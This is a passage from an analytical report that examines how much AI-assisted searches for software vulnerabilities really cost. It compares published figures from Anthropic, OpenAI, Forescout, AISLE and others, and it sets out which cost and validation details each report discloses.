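| | Project Memoria, 2020–21 | AI-assisted search, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
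| Targets | 14 stacks over the whole project | 10 stacks, seven of them studied before |
| Staff | Number and hours not given | About 80 hours of validation, number of people not given |
| Preparation | Researchers were still learning which flaws were common | 32 scanning rules, drawn partly from earlier findings |
| Result | Several published studies | 99 flaws, including 33 of 82 known ones |

The targets only partly overlapped. SecurityWeek counts 15 stacks in Project Memoria and Help Net Security counts 14, probably because SecurityWeek includes one in which the researchers found no flaws. Forescout's *AMNESIA:33* reports that the first study covered seven open-source stacks and found 33 flaws in four of them. Some of the human work therefore went into software in which researchers found no flaws at the time.

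The staffing is also hard to compare. Forescout's *Project Memoria* says the project grew out of a collaboration with another security firm, JSOF, and includes the flaws from that work in its results. Without everyone's hours, we can't tell whether "nine months" means one analyst's labor or the time a team took. At 160 hours a month, one analyst would work 1,440 hours in nine months, or 16 times the 90 hours. The last column of the table adds the one person-month assumed earlier for building the AI system.

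| Analysts in the manual work | Manual hours | Ratio to 90 hours | Ratio with 160 hours of preparation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,440 | 16 | 6 |
| Three | 4,320 | 48 | 17 |

The cost ratio is similar because labor accounts for most of the cost in both cases. Nine months of one analyst's work would cost $144,000 to $360,000 at the assumed wages. Model fees and 80 hours of validation would cost roughly $9,200 to $22,300, so the manual work would be about 14 to 17 times as expensive at the same wage. If the 80 hours were elapsed time for a team of two, that ratio would be roughly half as large.

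Forescout could also draw on its experience from Project Memoria when it wrote the rules. A firm without that experience would have to prepare for longer or accept a less effective search. But the second search also had a disadvantage, because Project Memoria's researchers had already found many of the flaws in seven of the stacks.

The two efforts also found different sets of flaws. The AI system found 66 new flaws but missed 49 of the 82 known ones, so the 90 hours of work did not reproduce the earlier results. A matched comparison would measure how long each method took to find a given number of new flaws of similar severity in the same code. Forescout's figures are evidence that its own team saved a lot of expert time on familiar software, but they can't establish a general speed-up.

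Forescout's dos Santos told Infosecurity Magazine that AI had "dramatically compressed the work" without removing the need for experts. The 80 hours of validation support his claim that experts are still needed. To test whether AI compressed the work, a firm could give two groups of similarly skilled researchers the same unfamiliar program and the same number of hours, and let only one group use a model.

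### Which comparisons the evidence permits

OpenAI's work on Linux is probably the closest match between a large AI search and what a broker buys. OpenAI spent about $2,064, including failed attempts, for each previously unknown flaw with an exploit that gives an ordinary user full control of the machine. In 2015 the broker Zerodium offered $50,000 for an exploit of this general type, about 24 times as much. However, this compares a cost with an old offer, and a broker might require an exploit that works on more systems.

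Even if the $50,000 offer still stood, nobody could expect to sell all 588 exploits at that price. They would cost $29.4 million in total, more than the US National Security Agency's entire 2013 budget for secretly buying vulnerabilities, which was $25.1 million according to the compilation. A large supply would push the price down, so multiplying a broker's offer by the number of AI finds does not give their market value.

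A campaign's full cost can be compared with the cost of expert labor if the campaign and the experts produce the same thing and the assumptions about hours are explicit. For Forescout, this gives a saving in working hours of between 6 and 48 times, a range that mostly reflects uncertainty about the human hours. Changes in broker prices for the same product can also indicate how scarce it is. If Crowdfense's actual payments for iPhone chains fell sharply while demand stayed steady, that would suggest that chains had become easier to produce.

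Dividing a broker's price for an exploit by the cost of running a model does not show how much cheaper discovery has become. Bounty totals don't show it either, unless the number of reports and the work that went into them are also known. Complete exploit chains for phones sell for the highest prices, but there are no public figures for what they cost to find with a model or measured figures for what they cost human researchers, so any claimed saving is a guess.

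## Whether anyone can check the figures

A report that a model found a zero-day for $50 claims both that the flaw is real and that finding it cost $50. Outsiders can often check the first claim. The software's maintainers can reproduce the flaw and release a fix, the public catalog of vulnerabilities (CVE) gives it a number, and trackers such as UC Berkeley's collect the cases. But none of this shows what the search cost. Maintainers who receive a report, for example, don't learn how many runs failed before the model found the flaw.

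### What Anthropic opens to inspection

Anthropic couldn't describe most of the flaws behind its April 2026 post because maintainers had not yet fixed them. Carlini and colleagues instead cited the severity review described earlier, in which contractors gave the same severity rating as the model on 89% of 198 reports. They also provided cryptographic hashes of unreleased reports and exploits.

Anthropic (2026) now keeps a public dashboard with much larger counts, covering findings by all its models.

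| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Six firms that work with Anthropic confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers won't fix, so maintainers would probably accept a smaller share as new vulnerabilities. The rate also may not hold for the remaining candidates, because the firms had reviewed only 17% of the total and Anthropic prioritizes the most serious ones.

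In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that contractors validated every report before it was sent. By November, 63% of the reports had gone to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic warns that the unchecked reports may include false positives.

The firms' severity ratings now cover 1,868 findings and match the model's exactly in 88.0% of cases. This is less impressive than it looks, because the firms rated 65% of the findings "high", so a model that labeled everything "high" would have matched them that often. Agreement was weakest for the highest severity ratings.

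| Model's rating | Findings | Firms gave the same rating |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 56% |
| High | 1,128 | 96% |
| Medium | 404 | 91% |
| Low | 34 | 79% |

The firms rated 189 findings as critical, while the model rated 302 as critical. The price per critical flaw would therefore be 1.6 times as high using the firms' ratings. The dashboard doesn't show whether reviewers saw the model's ratings before giving their own. Seeing them could have raised the agreement between the two.

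Maintainers disagreed with the model more often. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, compares the ratings in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Among findings that both had rated, the model classed 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic says this is because maintainers often apply their own project's rules, which the model doesn't have. That may be right, but someone who pays to find serious flaws in a project probably cares about the maintainers' rating.

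Checking 6,376 findings would cost between $319,000 and $3.2 million, at half an hour to two hours per finding and the $100 to $250 an hour assumed earlier. Anthropic publishes the results of this work but not its cost.

### Fifteen hashes and a ledger

A hash function turns a document into a short string. Anyone with the document can recompute the string, but nobody can feasibly recover the document from the string or write a different document that produces the same one. A researcher can therefore publish the string now and the document later, and readers can confirm that the two match. This proves that the researcher had the document when the string was published, but not that its contents are true. Carlini and colleagues point out that the files could be empty.

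Their post contains 15 of these hashes, for items such as browser exploits and flaws in cryptography libraries. They promised to replace each hash with the underlying document within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the flaw. For anything reported by the day of the post, April 7, that deadline was August 20 at the latest. In mid-July none of the 15 had been replaced, and it is unclear whether Anthropic has replaced them since.

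Readers can't match the April strings to entries in Anthropic's ledger, because the ledger uses a longer type of hash computed from a different kind of document. The ledger had 7,349 entries in November, and Anthropic reveals the project and type of flaw for each one when its disclosure window closes. Maintainers and other authorities had issued 230 CVE numbers for the findings, and the dashboard listed details for fewer than 100 of them. One of those is for the FreeBSD flaw that Carlini and colleagues described in April. None of the listed advisories concerns OpenBSD or FFmpeg, the two projects for which they published the cost of a search, so readers can't use the advisories to count the "several dozen" findings that the $20,000 paid for. The lack of advisories doesn't show that the findings were wrong, because maintainers can fix a flaw without issuing one.

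Outsiders have found problems in the ledger. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reported ten findings that had passed the 90-day deadline without being revealed. By about September, the dashboard listed 421 patched findings while the ledger listed 202. Garrity also noticed that the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones, and he questioned the share of findings that Anthropic called real. The withdrawals are weaker evidence than he suggests, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when an edit to the report changes its hash. But he was right to be wary of the counts, since in November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after finding that many reported flaws duplicated its other findings.

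Garrity also found 18 cases in which maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. Whether those flaws count as zero-days depends on when the model found them. Each ledger entry commits to a discovery time, which should help, but the hash proves only that the document existed when Anthropic published the hash. Anthropic notes that its "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the hash. The security firm AISLE had already found and fixed at least one flaw, in the encryption library OpenSSL, so two organizations paid to find it.

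The checks should become faster. For flaws reported from January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a publication target of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, instead of 90.

Neither the severity review nor the hashes concern cost. The document behind a ledger entry includes the code version, the location of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it, but not the number of runs, the tokens used or the price. Even if Anthropic published the documents behind all 7,349 entries, nobody could calculate the cost of a finding from them.

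### What could confirm a cost

The provider's usage record is the most direct evidence of what a search cost. When an outside researcher uses a provider's model, both have a copy of the bill, so either could confirm the other's figure. OpenAI, for example, could check the $3,476 that Anthropic's researchers reported spending on GPT-5 to search smart contracts. When a developer searches with its own model, as Anthropic did on OpenBSD and OpenAI did on Linux, no independent company has a copy, so an auditor would need access to the developer's internal logs.

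The log would have to cover a whole campaign. Adding a token count to each ledger entry would give only the cost of the runs that found something, which is the problem with the $50 figure. A developer could instead publish a hash of the full usage log when it announces a result and later give the log to an auditor. The auditor could use the hash to check whether anyone had removed failed runs after the announcement, but not whether anyone had left runs out before computing the hash.

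Repeating a search can test whether a reported price is typical, even without the original bill. Adam Kues's WordPress search cost $25 for one successful session. Twenty new sessions on the same unpatched version would cost about $500. If ten succeeded, the expected cost of a find would be about $50. If none did, the expected cost would probably be above $150. The testers would need a model trained before the flaw became public, with no internet access, and could run the test only while OpenAI still offered that model.

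Outsiders can check few of the expensive searches by repeating them. They can't freely buy access to Mythos Preview, and repeating the OpenBSD campaign at the same price would cost up to $20,000. With a second campaign, the estimate would still depend on only two results.

Readers can also check whether a report's numbers agree with each other, which can expose a problem but can't confirm a price. This check cast doubt on TrendAI's figure of $20 per WordPress plugin flaw. Forescout's $935 is consistent with its other numbers, but an incorrect bill could be too.

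### Did the search need an expensive model?

AISLE sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, in competition with the developers. Days after the Mythos Preview announcement, AISLE founder Stanislav Fort argued that much of the analysis in Anthropic's examples did not require such an expensive model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he describes giving the relevant code to eight small or cheap models, each with a single prompt and no tools.

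All eight models recognized the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One model worked out the whole flaw, another worked out part of it, and a third classified the code as safe.

At $0.11 per million tokens, a 5,000-token prompt costs about a twentieth of a cent. This covers only the cost of recognizing a flaw in code someone has already selected. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared Anthropic's task to finding a needle in a haystack and AISLE's to telling a needle from a single straw. Pesoli and colleagues make the same objection to any test on known flaws.

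Fort concedes that his results are an upper limit on what these models would achieve in an unaided search. He had also told them that the data in the FreeBSD function came from the network, and some prompts included hints, such as to consider numbers wrapping around. He argues that a good scaffold narrows the search in the same way before a model judges the code. Anthropic's scaffold partly does this by ranking files and giving each run one to focus on. But a file is much larger than a function, and the ranking doesn't show the model what kind of mistake to look for.

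A later addition to Fort's post shows why the search affects the cost so much. After another user reported that one of the cheap models still flagged a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function, Fort ran six models three times each on both the original and repaired versions. The models identified the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only one model was right every time, and its three correct answers on the repaired function can't rule out a high rate of false alarms on other code.

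Suppose a searcher runs such a model once on each of 10,000 functions, using 5,000 tokens per function.

| Share of safe functions flagged | Model fees | False reports | Cost of checking at 13 minutes each and $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5.50 | 100 | About $2,200 |
| 10% | $5.50 | 1,000 | About $22,000 |
| 67%, as on the repaired function | $5.50 | About 6,700 | About $144,000 |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because a repaired function still resembles the flawed one, which makes it an unusually hard test. Automatic tests could also remove many false reports before a person reads them. But even at 1%, checking costs 400 times as much as running the model. Fort accepts that a tool with many false alarms would overwhelm maintainers, and he says this supports his main argument that the system around the model matters more than the model.

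His better evidence comes from AISLE's full system, which had more than 180 externally validated CVEs across over 30 projects by April. In a comment on the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, he says it found six confirmed zero-days in curl, a widely used data transfer tool, after Mythos had scanned the code and the maintainers had fixed what it found. Mythos had found one. Garrity also reports one vulnerability among Mythos's five curl findings. Of the other four, three were false and one was a bug with no bearing on security.

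The curl result is good evidence that Anthropic's model missed some flaws, and that another system could find them in code that had just become harder to search. It doesn't show that small models can do the searching, because AISLE's system uses a range of models, including Anthropic's, and Fort doesn't say which of them found the six flaws. Fort also doesn't say what finding them cost, so AISLE may have spent far more or far less on curl than whoever ran Mythos.

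The controlled tests by Lu and colleagues give Fort some support, since a cheap DeepSeek model in a good scaffold had the lowest cost per success. To settle the dispute, both systems would have to search the same version of a program in full, and the reported cost would have to include every run and every hour of checking.

### How a figure changes in retelling

Fort's test reached a wide audience. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* names the security expert Bruce Schneier and the AI critic Gary Marcus among those who quoted it. Some retellings left out the conditions under which the result held.

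Compare the Cloud's *The AI cybersecurity cost equation that the Anthropic Mythos debate is missing* says a small model can detect the flaw "when wrapped in the right scaffolding", but Fort used a single prompt and no scaffold. Tunguz, in *The jagged frontier of AI security*, writes that the tested models cost 100 times less. Mythos Preview's input price of $25 per million tokens is about 230 times the cheapest model's $0.11, so Tunguz's figure understates that gap. It overstates the gap for DeepSeek R1, whose price of $1 is 25 times lower. These ratios don't measure the saving on a search, which would also depend on how many tokens each model used, how often it succeeded and how much checking its reports needed.

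Tunguz also repeats Fort's finding, based on one short piece of Java code, that small models gave fewer false alarms than most of the expensive ones. On the repaired FreeBSD function, five of the six cheap models gave at least one false alarm.

AISLE has simplified the result as well. Its *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* claims that most of the eight models "recovered the same analysis". That was true of the FreeBSD flaw, but only one model fully explained the OpenBSD flaw. Its *Your Security Shouldn't Depend on Someone Else's API* says a 4.7-billion-parameter model "finds" the flagship vulnerability when given the right harness. This may refer to a later test, but a reader who knows only the April test could easily think "finds" means the model also searched for the flaw.

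The OpenBSD figures have had a similar history. Pesoli and colleagues trace a common shorthand, the "$20,000 bug", to Anthropic's post. That shorthand omits several dozen other findings from the same spending. The $50 figure covers only the run that found the bug, out of about 1,000. The two figures differ by a factor of 400, and a reader may have seen only one of them.

Discussions of zero-days now cite a figure of $8.80 per successful exploit, but that figure comes from a test on known flaws. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang and colleagues (2024) gave a GPT-4 agent the public descriptions of 15 disclosed flaws and asked it to exploit them. An average run cost $3.52 and 40% of runs succeeded, so each success cost $3.52 ÷ 0.4 = $8.80. The calculation correctly includes failed runs, but it doesn't cover the cost of discovering a flaw, because the agent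 was told what was wrong with each target.

In the same study, the agent exploited only one of the 15 flaws without the descriptions, in five attempts at each. If those 75 runs also cost $3.52 each, the total was $264. The cost per successful run would then be between $53 (if all five attempts on the exploited flaw worked) and $264 (if only one did). Neither figure is the cost of finding a zero-day, because every target was known to contain a flaw.

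Xint's $4.24 figure is at the start of the same process. It is the cost of finding one flaw that Xint already knew about, but the title *The falling cost of a hack* makes it easy to read as the usual price of any hack.

### What each report discloses

The table below compares the reports' accounting using the fields that Pesoli and colleagues recommend. "Partly" means that a report gives an estimate, an incomplete count, or a total that includes the item without showing it separately. "Accepted" means confirmed by people outside the search, such as maintainers, and "scaffold" refers to the work of building the scaffold.

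| Search | Total runs | Failed runs | Candidates | Accepted | Human hours | Scaffold | Tokens | Price basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenBSD | Disclosed | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| Anthropic, Firefox (Opus 4.6) | Partly | Absent | Partly | Disclosed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Anthropic, smart contracts | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Disclosed |
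| OpenAI, Linux | Partly | Partly | Disclosed | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| Heelan, Linux | Disclosed | Partly | Partly | Disclosed | Absent | Disclosed (none used) | Partly | Absent |
| Searchlight Cyber, WordPress | Partly | Absent | Partly | Disclosed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Disclosed |
| Hacktron, OpenAI and others | Absent | Partly | Absent | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly |
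| Forescout, network stacks | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| TrendAI, WordPress plugins | Partly | Absent | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent |
| Xint, V8 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The rows for OpenAI, Forescout and TrendAI come from press accounts, and the row for Xint from its summary of the test, so fuller technical reports could fill some gaps. On this evidence, only 12 of the 80 cells are fully disclosed. Every search has at least some information about whether the flaws were real, but none has a complete token count or a full account of human hours.

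Some gaps matter more than others. Omitting the price basis is often minor if the report names the model and gives its token counts, because readers can look up the list price. Omitting the number of runs is more serious for a search like Xint's, because readers can't tell whether the price includes failures. Forescout gives the total bill, so an exact count of human hours would be more useful there than the number of runs.

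Most of these numbers would be easy to publish. Hacktron's report on its Chrome exploit gave the cost and the number of requests and tokens, none of which helps an attacker. Human hours are harder to report because someone has to record them during the search. Pesoli and colleagues suggest publishing totals for a whole campaign, which would avoid revealing private prompts or details of an exploit.

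### Incentives

Nearly everyone in this dispute has something to sell. A low cost per find helps Anthropic and OpenAI sell models and helps security firms such as Forescout, TrendAI and Xint attract customers. AISLE benefits if buyers believe the system matters more than the model. VulnCheck sells the kind of vulnerability data that Garrity criticizes Anthropic for leaving out. An independent researcher has less to sell but may still gain a reputation from a striking find.

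These interests don't show that any figure is wrong, and some of the people who reported the figures also published facts that weakened their own case. Anthropic lowered its counts in November, and Fort released the full transcripts of his tests and added the results on repaired code. Garrity's counts come from a public ledger, so Anthropic or anyone else can repeat them.

Knowing what an organization stands to gain from the figures it reports helps a reader decide which missing number to ask for. For OpenAI's Linux search, that number was the count of previously unknown flaws. For AISLE, it is the full cost of its curl search, broken down by model. For a security firm with one impressive find, it is how many other programs the firm searched that year without finding anything.
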